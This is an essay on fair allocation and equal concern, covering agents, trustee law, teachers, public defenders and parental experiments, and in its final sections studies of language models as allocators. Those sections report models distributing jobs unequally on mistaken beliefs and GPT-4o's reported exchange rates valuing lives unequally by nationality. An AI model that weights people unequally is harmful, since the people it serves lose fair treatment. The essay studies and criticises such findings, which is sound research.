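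An agent who cares about Ben will count his hurt as a loss. Suppose getting any share smaller than Ana's would hurt him enough to cancel half a unit of good. Eight hours for Ana and two for Ben would then produce 6.57 units, less than the 6.71 from equal hours, so an agent who maximises the total should divide her time equally. The same is true whenever the hurt exceeds 0.36 units. But if she can reduce the hurt by explaining herself, the unequal division may be better again. She should also disregard any part of Ben's unhappiness that comes from wanting Ana to have less, since this is one of the external preferences that Dworkin excluded.

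### Shares that principals can check

An explanation helps only if Ben believes it. He can count the agent's hours, but he can't inspect her attitude towards him, and he would struggle to check her estimates of marginal benefit. If she secretly prefers Ana, she can always say that Ana gains more. Under a rule of equal hours, he could see from her timesheet if she gave Ana more time.

Suppose an honest agent would give Ana eight hours and Ben two, and a biased agent would give all ten to her favourite, who is equally likely to be Ana or Ben. The biased agent would produce 6.32 units if she favoured Ana and 3.16 if she favoured Ben, an average of 4.74. Equal hours produce 6.71 with either agent. A rule requiring equal hours is therefore better on average than leaving the agent free to choose if the chance that she is biased is above about 16 per cent.

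Ben could check a minimum of four hours for each principal just as easily as he could check equal hours. Under this rule, an honest agent would give Ana six hours and produce 6.90 units. A biased agent would give six hours to whichever principal she favours, producing 6.67 units on average. On these figures, the minimum does better than equal hours unless the agent is at least 85 per cent likely to be biased.

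Under either rule, the agent can still favour one principal without changing anyone's hours. She can give Ana the mornings, when she works best, and Ben the end of the day, when she is tired.

Principals can sometimes reduce suspicion by dividing the resource permanently. Lorman's *Trust Administration in Illinois* describes *McNeil v. McNeil* (2002), a case about a single trust for four children. The Delaware Supreme Court thought it rational to split the trust into four because the children's families had different needs and separate funds would reduce disputes over uneven distributions.

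Because checking is difficult, principals have good reason to limit their agent's discretion. This doesn't show that an agent who gives unequal shares lacks equal concern, since the argument is about protecting principals from agents who do lack it.

### What trustees owe

Section 803 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that many American states have adopted, requires a trustee with two or more beneficiaries to act impartially, "giving due regard to the beneficiaries' respective interests". The official comment, which the Kansas Judicial Council printed with the section, explains that trustees must treat beneficiaries equitably in light of the trust's purposes and terms, but not necessarily equally. Pennsylvania put this explanation into its statute, and PocketLaw's *Impartiality* reproduces the wording.

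The Illinois General Assembly's *760 ILCS 3/803* also requires trustees to consider any sign that the trust is meant to favour someone. If a father's trust deed favours his elder daughter, a trustee who pays her more is carrying out his preference and may still care about both daughters equally.

Often "equal shares" has no clear meaning for a trustee, because beneficiaries are entitled to different things. CALI's *Duty of Impartiality*, part of a textbook on trusts, gives the example of a trust that must provide income for a daughter and leave enough money to set up a second trust for the grandchildren. The daughter would benefit most from assets that pay the highest income now, while the grandchildren would benefit most from assets that pay little but grow. The law requires the trustee to produce a reasonable income while preserving the capital.

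*Edge & Ors v Pension Ombudsman & Anor* (1999), decided by the England and Wales Court of Appeal, shows how unequal an impartial decision can be. The trustees of a pension fund for staff of industrial training boards had found a surplus of £29.9 million, and had to reduce it or risk losing part of the fund's tax exemption. They used an estimated £6.6 million to improve the pensions of members still in service on 1 April 1994, £2.9 million to reduce employees' contributions and £10.9 million to reduce employers' contributions, and kept the rest in reserve. People who had already retired received only their usual cost-of-living increases. Eric Nicholson, who was about to lose his job after more than 25 years, missed the improvement by three months.

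Nicholson relied on a version of the argument from payment. He said that people who were in the scheme before March 1992 had largely generated the surplus, and that the trustees were giving some of it to newcomers at the earlier members' expense.

The Pensions Ombudsman upheld his complaint. The Ombudsman accepted that impartial trustees may give some beneficiaries less than others, or even nothing, but said they must not do so out of "undue partiality". The High Court reversed this decision, and the Court of Appeal agreed. In its view, the duty to act impartially means only that trustees must use a power for its proper purpose, consider everything relevant and ignore everything irrelevant. Trustees who do this may prefer one group to another. These trustees were entitled to consider that employers were struggling in a recession, that the scheme needed members who would keep contributing,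 and that existing pensions already rose with prices.

The court expected trustees to give weight to the claims of those whose payments produced a surplus, and said that members would have a strong claim if a surplus plainly came from their past contributions. But the trustees could weigh that claim against other considerations. The ombudsman had not established how much of the surplus came from people like Nicholson, or that the trustees had overlooked the question.

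Nicholson also had grounds for suspicion. Employers had appointed nine of the twenty trustees, current employees had supplied nine more, and the other two represented members of a separate closed fund. None represented the pensioners. The court still required the challengers to prove that the trustees had acted improperly, because the scheme's rules specified who the trustees should be.

Trustees can meet this legal duty without showing equal concern. They decide how much weight each relevant consideration should have, and a judge can't overrule them merely because he would have weighed things differently. A trustee who cared half as much about pensioners as about current staff could probably satisfy the law if she considered both groups and made a decision that a reasonable trustee might have made. The court deferred to the trustees partly because they were likely to know more about the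 scheme than a judge could. They may still have treated Nicholson unfairly, even though the court found that they had acted lawfully.

### Ms Higgins's pupils

In *Whom Must We Treat Equally for Educational Opportunity to Be Equal?* (1988), the sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a teacher, Ms Higgins, who wants to give her third-grade reading class equal opportunity. He considered five principles for dividing her time. The Center for Ethics and Education's *Navigating Educational Opportunity Teaching Guide* (2020) turns them into an exercise in which students place each principle on a grid, with ways of dividing her time down one side and reasons for doing so across the top.

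Suppose a teacher has an hour to spare for four pupils. Hal reads best and Ida tries hardest. Jon has no books at home and had a bad teacher last year. Kim was born with a condition that makes reading difficult, and she reads worst.

| Principle | Reason for giving a pupil more time | Who gets the most |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic equality | None | Nobody (15 minutes each) |
| Moralistic justice ("meritocratic" in the guide) | Effort | Ida |
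| Weak humane justice | Disadvantages from home or earlier schooling | Jon |
| Strong humane justice | Disadvantages of any kind, including genetic ones | Kim |
| Utilitarianism | Performance, with her attention as a prize | Hal |

Under democratic equality, Ms Higgins doesn't need to know anything about her pupils' histories, and parents can check that she is following it. But fifteen minutes might hardly help Hal, who can already read, and would be far too little for Kim.

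Under moralistic justice, Ida's effort gives her a claim to the extra time, even if that time would do more for somebody else. But effort depends partly on past success. If Jon has struggled for two years because of poor teaching, he may have stopped trying, and Ms Higgins would then be withholding help from him because other people had failed him.

Weak humane justice would require the teacher to make up for those failures. To follow it, she has to know whether a child reads badly because of upbringing or genes, and teachers can seldom tell. Even if she could tell, Kim might ask why Jon's bad luck in parents and teachers deserves attention when her own bad luck at birth doesn't.

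Strong humane justice meets Kim's claim, but it may require more time than Ms Higgins has. The Crooked Timber blog post *More on Equity and Equality in Education* (2009) considers the related principle that disability should not predict achievement. Even enormous spending on children with severe cognitive disabilities wouldn't make their achievement equal to other children's, so schools could satisfy the principle only by holding other children back. The writer keeps the principle anyway, because he thinks it is only one of several that govern education. Ms Higgins could likewise give Kim the largest share and stop when further help would take too much time from the others.

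Jencks's utilitarian gives the best readers more attention to encourage everyone to read well. This differs from the utilitarianism of Singer and Harsanyi, under which a teacher would give each minute to whoever gained most from it. That might be Kim, or Jon if he could catch up quickly with a little help. Prizes could still increase the total gain if they made all four pupils work harder, but Kim is unlikely to compete for a prize she can't win.

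Jencks thought equal opportunity stays popular because people define it differently without realising how deeply they disagree. All these principles apply to every pupil alike, so a parent who asks Ms Higgins to treat the children equally hasn't told her which one to use.

### Lawyers with too many clients

Lawyers owe each client a minimum of competent and diligent work. The American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, which most states have adopted in some form, require this on every case, and the official comment says that a lawyer must control her workload to make it possible. If her duties to one client would seriously limit what she could do for another, she has a conflict of interest.

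In Formal Opinion 06-441 (2006), the association's ethics committee applied these rules to public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer. A defender whose workload keeps her from representing her clients competently must not accept new ones. If she still has too many clients, she must try to transfer some of her cases, and ask the court's permission to withdraw if that permission is required.

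Suppose a defender has 100 hours and ten clients, each of whom needs at least 12 hours for a competent defence. If she divided her time equally, each client would get ten hours, which is too little. If she concentrated on eight of them, the other two would get almost nothing. The rules allow neither, so she has to find other lawyers for two clients. She can then give the remaining eight 12 hours each, with four left over.

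The rules don't require her to divide those four hours equally, and real clients need different amounts of work. A murder case takes far more than a shoplifting case. The minimum doesn't depend on payment either, since a public defender's clients don't pay her fee.

If the court won't let her withdraw, the committee advises her to do as much as she reasonably can for everyone. Equal shares may then be best if ten hours of work is nearly as good as 12. But if a ten-hour defence is almost worthless, equal shares would leave all ten people badly defended. It might be better to defend eight properly and draw lots for the two who go without, although she would then be failing in her duty to those two.

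### The unhappy customer

A defender's duties cover her client's case but not his personal problems, such as a failing marriage. In a 2006 blog post about a talk by Dworkin, the writer Julian Sanchez asked how far equal concern extends. The owner of an ice-cream parlour treats her customers equally by charging them the same prices and giving them the same service. She doesn't owe extra sprinkles and a free second scoop to a customer who has just been through a break-up, though she might well owe him extra time and attention if he were her friend.

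The second scoop would probably do the unhappy customer more good than anyone else in the shop, so an agent responsible for how all her customers' lives went would have a reason to give it to him. But the owner's role makes her responsible for only a small part of their lives, and within that part his need is no greater than theirs. She may pay for his extra scoop from her own profits, provided that the next customer still gets what he paid for.

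The owner's role limits what she owes people in the ordinary course of business, but it doesn't cancel what anyone would owe to a person in danger. If a customer collapsed, she would have to call an ambulance and leave the others waiting.

Sanchez observes that some consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, will deny that roles raise a separate question. They would ask only whether free scoops did more good than harm. But they could still recommend equal service, because the owner can't reliably tell who is unhappy, and customers would soon learn to pretend they were.

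Sanchez was mainly interested in whether government has a limited role like the owner's. Dworkin thought it didn't, at least where money was concerned, because the state makes the laws that determine who owns what. A commenter on the post raised a challenge from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. If justice requires institutions to distribute wealth equally, Cohen asked, why doesn't it require individuals to give when institutions fall short? If he is right, the owner may owe something to people who are badly off, but she would owe it because she has money to spare, and it wouldn't have to be ice cream.

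### Fair principles for AI systems

Tradition and law have largely settled the duties of shopkeepers and trustees, but the designers of an AI assistant have to decide its role. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, reject the common proposals that AI systems should do what people intend and that they should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance when several parties are involved. An assistant can't decide whether to help Ana or Ben first just by trying to be helpful. Both proposals also neglect the need to justify an AI system's conduct to the people it affects, who may have very different moral beliefs.

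Gabriel and Keeling propose that AI systems should follow principles that come from a fair process. Their proposal develops Gabriel's argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that designers should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than try to identify the true ones. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that we must ask who chooses the principles, and recommends a fair process of social deliberation, analogous to democracy.

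On this view, an assistant should give a larger share to someone with a stronger claim if fairly chosen principles require it. The people who share an assistant could have an equal say in choosing its principles and still adopt one that produces very unequal shares, such as answering urgent medical questions first. A user who then waited an hour for help with a spreadsheet would have no grounds to complain of unfairness, because he had the same say as everyone else in choosing the rule.

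A fair process is harder to identify when some people have much more at stake than others. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies Broome's rule of proportion to this problem. But if people with stronger claims get more say over the principles, someone has to judge how strong those claims are before there are agreed principles for judging them. If everyone gets an equal say, nine users who need help with spreadsheets can outvote one who has a medical emergency. They have much less reason to do that if they choose the rule before any of them knows who will have the emergency.

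## What an allocation reveals about concern

Ben can see from the timesheet that his agent spent eight hours on Ana and two on him, but at least three explanations fit those figures:

- The agent cares about them equally, and a given number of hours does Ana twice as much good.
- The hours do them equal good, but the agent gives Ana twice Ben's weight.
- The agent cares about them equally and the hours do them equal good, but she wrongly believes that Ana gains double.

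Suppose the agent maximises a weighted sum and both benefit functions are square roots, as before. Let w be Ana's weight divided by Ben's, and let c be how many times as much good the agent believes a given number of hours does Ana. Then

Ana's hours / Ben's hours = (w × c)²

Ana has four times as many hours as Ben, so w × c must be 2. Ben can work out the product from the timesheet, but not w or c separately. Economists call this an identification problem, because different causes would produce the same data.

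Equal hours are no easier to interpret. They show only that w × c is 1, which would also be true if the agent believed Ana gained twice as much as Ben and gave her half his weight. Ana would then have a grievance that nobody could detect from the timesheet. Similarly, a father who prefers his son may give both children the same pocket money because he is ashamed of the preference.

### Separating the explanations

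Ben could work out w if he knew the agent's own estimate of c. Judging her by the true value of c instead would make an honest mistake look like favouritism. He could ask her for her estimate, but if she prefers Ana, she may have persuaded herself that Ana is the more promising of the two.

Watching how an agent responds when the benefits change also helps. Suppose three agents believe that Ana gains twice as much as Ben from the same number of hours, and each agent gives them five hours apiece. The first maximises the sum of the benefits, with double weight on Ben's, the second maximises their product, and the third follows a rule of equal hours. If Ana's advantage rises from two to three times, the first agent gives her 6.9 hours and the others still give her five. If Ben's formula then changes so that every hour does him one unit of good, the second agent gives Ana three hours and twenty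 minutes, while the third still gives her five.

The most direct way to test for favouritism is to swap the principals' situations, as in the symmetry test. Suppose an agent gives Ana 16 times as many hours as Ben, but gives them equal hours after they swap formulas. If w is Ana's weight relative to Ben's, and c is how many times more the agent believes the person with the better formula gains, the ratio of Ana's hours to Ben's is (w × c)² before the swap and (w / c)² after it. Multiplying the two ratios gives w⁴ = 16, so Ana's weight is twice Ben's. Dividing the first by the second gives c⁴ = 16, so the agent also believes that whoever has the better formula gains twice as much.

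If the weights were equal, the two ratios would multiply to 1. This holds for any agent in the alpha-fair family, so Ben can check for favouritism without knowing how averse to inequality the agent is. But the swap has to change the agent's beliefs as well as the facts. A teacher convinced that girls learn to read faster will keep giving a girl more time after the facts have changed, even if he cares about all his pupils equally.

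### Estimates from American and Indian families

Parents can rarely swap their children's situations, so economists first tried to infer parents' concern from ordinary family records. Behrman, Pollak and Taubman estimated American parents' indifference curves from data on siblings, including twins. They compared the schooling parents gave each child with the child's adult earnings. For rural south India, Behrman used the nutrients each child ate and body measurements that indicate health.

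*Peeking into the black box of economic models of the household* explains that these studies assume parents act as if they were maximising their preferences over their children's expected results. Those results depend on what parents provide and on each child's endowments, such as genetic characteristics. Because nobody had measured the endowments, the researchers assumed particular mathematical forms for the parents' preferences and for the way schooling or food produces results. If those forms are wrong, the estimates of concern may be wrong too.

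The American curves were close to the neutral Cobb-Douglas shape in two generations, so parents cared considerably about inequality. They gave slightly more weight to girls and to older children. Behrman thought a statistical bias probably made the parents look more like investors than they were, in which case they may have compensated for differences in endowments.

These estimates leave out the possibility that parents value equal schooling for its own sake. Cobb-Douglas parents, who care about how their children turn out, may give children of unequal talent the same schooling. Parents who follow a rule of treating their children alike may do the same, even if they care only about how much they spend on each child.

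In the Indian estimates, parents' curves were again roughly Cobb-Douglas when food was relatively abundant. In the lean season, parents behaved much more like investors, giving food to the children whose health would gain most from it. They also gave more weight to boys and to older children. Children whose mother was not in the household were given less weight.

A parent might feed a boy more because he will earn more, without caring more about him. Behrman therefore accounted for expected wages and still found a preference for boys. This makes unequal concern more likely but doesn't prove it. Parents who expected sons to support them in old age could give boys' health extra weight for their own benefit while having equal intrinsic concern for their sons and daughters.

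The apparent loss of inequality aversion in the lean season could also be a response to a threshold in how much food a child needs. If half a ration each would leave two children dangerously weak, parents who dislike inequality may still give most or all of the food to one of them. In a model that assumes smoothly declining marginal benefit, that choice would look like indifference to inequality.

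### Ten tickets for an hour of tutoring

An experimenter can control the benefits instead of guessing them. Berry, Dizon-Ross and Jagnani (2020), in *Not Playing Favorites*, studied 289 families in rural Malawi, each with two children in grades 5 to 7. Both children would take a maths test and receive money according to their scores. Before the test, one child in each family would get an hour of tutoring. The parent divided ten lottery tickets between the children, and the child whose ticket was drawn got the tutor. A parent could choose the child outright by giving them all ten tickets.

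The researchers asked parents what each child would score with and without the hour of tutoring. On average, parents expected it to raise the weaker child's score from 53 to 64 out of 100 and the stronger child's from 68 to 82. Family records don't include parents' own estimates of the benefits. The estimates didn't have to be accurate, because the researchers wanted to explain the parents' choices.

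Each child's payment was a fixed sum plus a rate for every point above a threshold. The researchers varied both parts across five scenarios. Every parent divided the tickets in all five, knowing that one scenario, picked at random, would count.

Berry and colleagues describe parents' preferences with a function of four terms. If x₁ and x₂ are the children's tickets and R₁ and R₂ are their expected payments, the parent maximises

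k₁(R₁ + R₂) − k₂|R₁ − R₂| − k₃|x₁ − x₂| + k₄(x₁ − x₂)

The vertical bars mean the size of a difference, whichever child is ahead. The first term rewards a high total, the second penalises unequal results, and the third penalises an unequal split of tickets. The fourth allows the parent to prefer giving tickets to a particular child. Most earlier economic studies of families in effect set k₃ to zero.

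The lottery makes it easy to detect a parent who cares only about the total. She should give all ten tickets to the child with more to gain, because each ticket moved to that child raises the expected total by the same amount. This holds even if she dislikes risk, because the lottery has only two possible outcomes and splitting the tickets gives her some chance of the one with the smaller total.

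| Payment scheme (in kwacha) | All tickets to the stronger child | Five tickets each | All tickets to the weaker child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a point for both | 25% | 42% | 13% |
| 100 a point for the stronger, 10 for the weaker | 36% | 30% | 14% |
| 100 a point for the weaker, 10 for the stronger | 15% | 42% | 25% |
| 10 a point for both, plus 1,000 for the weaker | 24% | 36% | 17% |
| 100 a point for the weaker, 10 for the stronger plus 6,000 | 24% | 33% | 25% |

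Parents divided the ten tickets equally in a little over a third of their choices and gave all ten to one child in 44 per cent. When the higher rate of return moved from the stronger child to the weaker, parents gave the weaker child 1.6 more tickets on average, but parents who cared only about the total return would have moved all ten.

The fixed sums test whether parents wanted equal results. A gift of 1,000 kwacha, about 70 per cent of an adult's daily wage, put the weaker child ahead without changing what tutoring was worth. A parent trying to equalise the payments should then have moved tickets to the stronger child, but the weaker child's average rose slightly, from 4.4 tickets to 4.7. Giving the stronger child 6,000 kwacha did not shift tickets towards the weaker one either. The researchers estimated k₂ and found no sign that parents disliked unequal results.

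On average, parents gave up about 40 per cent of the difference in earnings between the best and worst ways of dividing the tickets. A parent who always gave each child five tickets would lose exactly half of that difference, and one who gave all ten to the child with less to gain would lose all of it. The 40 per cent therefore reflects favouritism and other motives as well as equal division. Using the four-term function, the researchers estimated that the average parent valued an exactly equal division in itself at about 1,300 kwacha, or roughly 90 per cent of a day's wage.

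Some simpler explanations of the parents' choices don't fit the evidence. In a practice lottery with two cash prizes, 97 per cent of parents put every ticket on the larger prize, so they understood how to maximise a return. Only two parents said they would have chosen differently if they had been certain of the scores. Indifference can't explain the 19 per cent who split the tickets equally in all five scenarios, since a tenfold change in one child's rate should have given anyone who was previously indifferent a reason to favour one child.

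A more serious worry is that some parents may have tried to guess which answer the surveyors approved of, since the surveyors told them how to divide the tickets if they wanted equal tickets, equal payments or the highest total. Berry and colleagues reply that the stakes were high, and that parents in an earlier Malawian experiment, who had no such coaching, also divided tickets as equally as they could.

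The experiment is less informative about favouritism. In the last scenario, giving every ticket to the weaker child would have raised the total and narrowed the gap for almost all families, yet 24 per cent of parents gave every ticket to the stronger child. Parents who had chosen one child in the first scenario also tended to choose the same child again. They may have loved that child more, or thought tutoring would help that child more in later life. The fourth term combines these motives, so even this experiment can't separate unequal concern from beliefs about benefits the researchers didn't control.

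### Concern or a sharing rule

A parent who gives each child five tickets in every scenario passes the symmetry test, even if the parent secretly prefers one child and is only following a rule of equal division.

The parents' choices look more like a rule of equal division than a dislike of inequality that grows with the gap. Parents chose five tickets each far more often than a split of four and six. In some of their estimates, the researchers applied a fixed penalty to any unequal split because this matched the raw choices more closely. A parent who was weighing the children's interests would have little reason to care so much about the step from five tickets to six.

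Still, parents seem to have followed the rule sincerely. The children knew only that a lottery would decide who got the tutor, so an unequal division of tickets would not have started a quarrel at home. Parents who would pay more to keep the tickets equal also divided their school spending and time more equally among their children. Parents may adopt a rule because they care about their children and don't trust themselves to judge between them fairly.

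The parents' own explanation is only partly convincing. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Much Do Parents Care about Investing Equally in Their Kids?* (2021), Dizon-Ross recalls parents saying that it was fair for one child to earn more through ability or effort. That would explain why they didn't compensate a child for a lower score, but not why they ignored the fixed sums, which no child had earned.

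The tickets also gave the children only an equal chance of tutoring, since one child would get the whole hour and the other nothing. Machina's mother, who would rather toss a coin than hand a treat to either child, would also have given each child five tickets. Berry and colleagues acknowledge that parents might behave differently when they can divide the input itself. A mother who gives each child five tickets might spend forty minutes of a free hour with the one who is struggling.

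Dizon-Ross suggests that a parent who wants equal inputs might turn down a scholarship because it is for only one child. The experiment did not test this. If refusing the scholarship did nothing for the other child, equal concern could not justify the refusal. The parent might have other reasons, such as preventing resentment, but she would be putting the rule ahead of one child's interests.

The published article, *Not Playing Favorites* (Berry, Dizon-Ross and Jagnani, 2025), adds a second experiment and reports that parents in the two experiments would give up between 15 and 45 per cent of their earnings to equalise what they invest in each child. Parents in higher-income countries also cared about equal results. That may be a real difference between countries, but the Malawian families received real money and real tutoring, while the second experiment was a hypothetical online survey in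 which favouring equal results cost parents nothing (Berry and Dizon-Ross, 2024, *Not Playing Favorites*).

### A worse test for everybody

Members of the public also favour equal provision when they decide for strangers. Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in a Setting of Budget Constraints*, asked people to choose between two screening tests for colon cancer. The budget would cover either a cheap test for the whole population, which would save 1,000 lives, or a better test for only half of it, which would save 1,100.

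| Group | Number asked | Chose the cheap test for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective jurors | 568 | 56% |
| Medical ethicists | 74 | 53% |
| Experts in medical decision making | 73 | 41% |

Most of those who chose the cheap test cited fairness. Others thought leaving out half the population would be politically impossible, or that 100 extra lives were too few to justify it.

Equal concern doesn't obviously favour the cheap test. If officials drew lots to decide who got the better one, everybody would start with the same chance of being screened, and with a 10 per cent better chance of being saved than under the cheap test. Someone who still prefers the cheap test must value something other than equal prospects of survival, such as a public assurance that the health service has left nobody out.

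Follow-up work suggests that many people were applying a rule about covering everyone. In 2000, Ubel and colleagues reported that support for the cheaper test was much weaker when neither test could reach the whole population. People who consistently disliked unequal coverage should still have preferred the cheaper test, because it reached more of the population. *Preference for Equity as a Framing Effect* (2001), by members of the same group, concluded that the preference also depends on how a question describes the population.

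Any rule about reaching everyone has the problem that "everyone" depends on how the group is defined. A test that covers everyone in one county covers only half the people in two counties of equal population, but the same people live or die wherever an official draws the boundary. If her choice changes with the boundary, she is responding to how the group is described, because nobody's interests have changed.

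### Language models as mayors

Researchers have begun to put language models in charge of allocations, which lets the researchers repeat the same choice under many conditions. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models each play the mayor of a small town and assign jobs to its members, twelve smaller language models of unequal ability. The jobs were mathematical problems and research questions, arranged in 63 sequences of 50. A member earned a commission for every job it received, whether or not it succeeded, and the mayor could give a failed job to someone else.

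The benchmark measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all the members receive the same number of jobs and approaches 1 as one member receives them all. It measures return as the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost. A mayor's overall score is

(1 − Gini) × return

A mayor with a Gini coefficient of 0.4 and a return of 50 would score 30. The researchers also ran simple rules for comparison. The reported scores differ slightly from the products of the averages shown here.

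| Mayor | 1 − Gini | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had fewest jobs | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: members with the highest returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Rule: random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

A rule that gave each job to whoever had received the fewest jobs beat all 20 models, and choosing at random beat 15 of them. All the models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

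The models distributed jobs more unequally than a random rule would, without gaining most of the efficiency that inequality could have produced. In the table, no model reached a return of 70, while a mayor who cared only about efficiency could have achieved about 122. These results give reason to doubt Shi and colleagues' conclusion that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation because they accepted severe inequality for the sake of efficiency.

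Mistaken beliefs explain part of this. Each mayor started with a table of its members' scores on general tests, and some mayors kept trusting those scores after the members' actual results contradicted them. For Grok-4, the number of jobs a member received had a correlation of 0.88 with its initial test scores but only 0.26 with its actual return. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, the figures were 0.56 and 0.76. A mayor who overrates members with high test scores can produce a very unequal allocation without caring more about those members or placing a high value on efficiency.

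The benchmark also separates return from the members' welfare. In Ana and Ben's case, efficiency meant more good for the two of them. Here the town gets the correct answers and the members get the commissions. If each commission does its recipient the same amount of good, a utilitarian who cared only about the members would not mind who received a job. She might even welcome failures, since a failed job can produce a second commission. The benchmark therefore tests how a model balances an equal division of work against an employer's output. A model could follow its instructions to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" without any concern for the members.

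The overall score reflects a judgement about how to balance the two aims. The researchers multiplied them so that a mayor could not score well by sacrificing one entirely. Yet the rule that favours the highest returns outscores every model, even though its allocations are by far the most unequal in the table. A different formula could reverse that order even if every mayor made the same decisions.

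Changes in wording affected how fair the models' allocations were. When the researchers restricted DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. In another experiment, which tested ten models, promising rewards for equal distributions or threatening penalties for unequal ones raised average fairness by 0.08 and lowered the average return. Appeals to fairness as a norm or an intrinsic value raised average fairness by only 0.02 to 0.03.

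The contractor's weights depended on a bonus, and a caring agent's should not. But a model can also infer from a threat in its instructions what the people in charge want, and an obedient assistant might comply regardless of what it cared about. The results show that instructions can shift the allocation, but not whether the model has any concern.

### Models as recipients

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge their own shares. Each model imagined being one of four people, usually pirates, who had divided ten items. In one example, the model had to say whether its share was acceptable when it valued the whole treasure at $236 and its share at $73. Each model answered the same questions as 150 people, with the same information, giving about 1,500 answers per model.

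They compared several standards of fairness. Dworkin's envy test requires that nobody prefer another person's bundle to their own. Proportionality requires that each of the four people get at least a quarter of the total by their own valuation. The share worth $73 meets this standard because a quarter of $236 is $59. People can't always divide whole items in a way that meets these standards, so weaker versions allow for one item's difference.

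People and models ranked these standards in much the same order, but most models were stricter. When these models could see everyone's bundles, they usually accepted a division that passed the envy test but were much less willing than people to accept one that met only a weaker standard. Individual models gave the same answer as the matched person 55 to 67 per cent of the time. The most advanced reasoning models did not agree with people more often than the smaller ones did.

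How the researchers asked the question mattered at least as much as the division. They asked some participants whether their share was acceptable and others whether they wanted to swap with another pirate, and took a refusal to swap as a sign that the share was fair.

| Participant | Accepted the share | Declined to swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |
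| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

Han and colleagues argue that these questions pose different decisions, not just the same one in different words. That seems right, since a person can think her share fair and still want a better one. But they also found that replacing "acceptable" with "fair" lowered approval across the models, while changing the pirates into siblings, competitors or refugees generally made little difference. So the answers are some evidence of a stable standard, but also of sensitivity to wording.

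The swaps come closer to measuring concern for others. In one version, participants knew how each of the other pirates valued the bundles. When a swap would leave both sides at least as well off, people chose it less than half the time, while every model chose it more than 80 per cent of the time. A substantial fraction of people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

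A person who gives up part of an imaginary treasure may be showing what she would do with a real one. A model's choice to keep imaginary treasure is harder to interpret, because the model would have no use for real treasure either. It may be predicting what a pirate would say. A model that bargains hard for its own share might still divide other people's goods impartially, just as a lawyer who negotiates hard for a client can judge a competition fairly.

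### Prices for lives

A third approach directly estimates how much weight a model gives different people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. They used choices about saving different numbers of people in different countries to calculate exchange rates between lives. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

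This method resembles the symmetry test, because the good at stake is always a life and only the person's nationality changes. If the exchange rates are sound, they are better evidence of unequal weights than anything in the mayor experiment. But the size of an exchange rate also depends on how strongly the model responds to the number of lives saved. Suppose the fitted utility of saving N people from a country is a + b ln N, and a is higher by 0.46 for one country than for another. If b is 1, one life from the first country is worth about 1.6 from the second. If b is 0.2, it is worth about ten. The preference for the first country is equally slight in both cases, but the exchange rate is higher in the second because that model hardly distinguishes between saving a few people and saving many.

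Forced choices can also make a model appear to have a preference it lacks. A model that values two lives equally still has to pick one, and it may pick according to a habit of association unrelated to their worth. If the habit is consistent, the fitted utilities will differ. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticised the finding on these grounds in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They reported that GPT-4o's apparent ranking of countries largely disappeared when it could answer that neither outcome was better.

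A defender of the original finding can reply that real allocators often have to choose. If a model must send the only ambulance to one of two patients and always picks the patient from one particular country, the other patient goes without, even if the model would have called the choice a tie when given that option. Such consistent tie-breaking is a reason to make the model choose by lot, but it isn't evidence that the model would let ten people die to save one. Testing for that requires a choice between groups of different sizes, with the option to answer that it has no preference.
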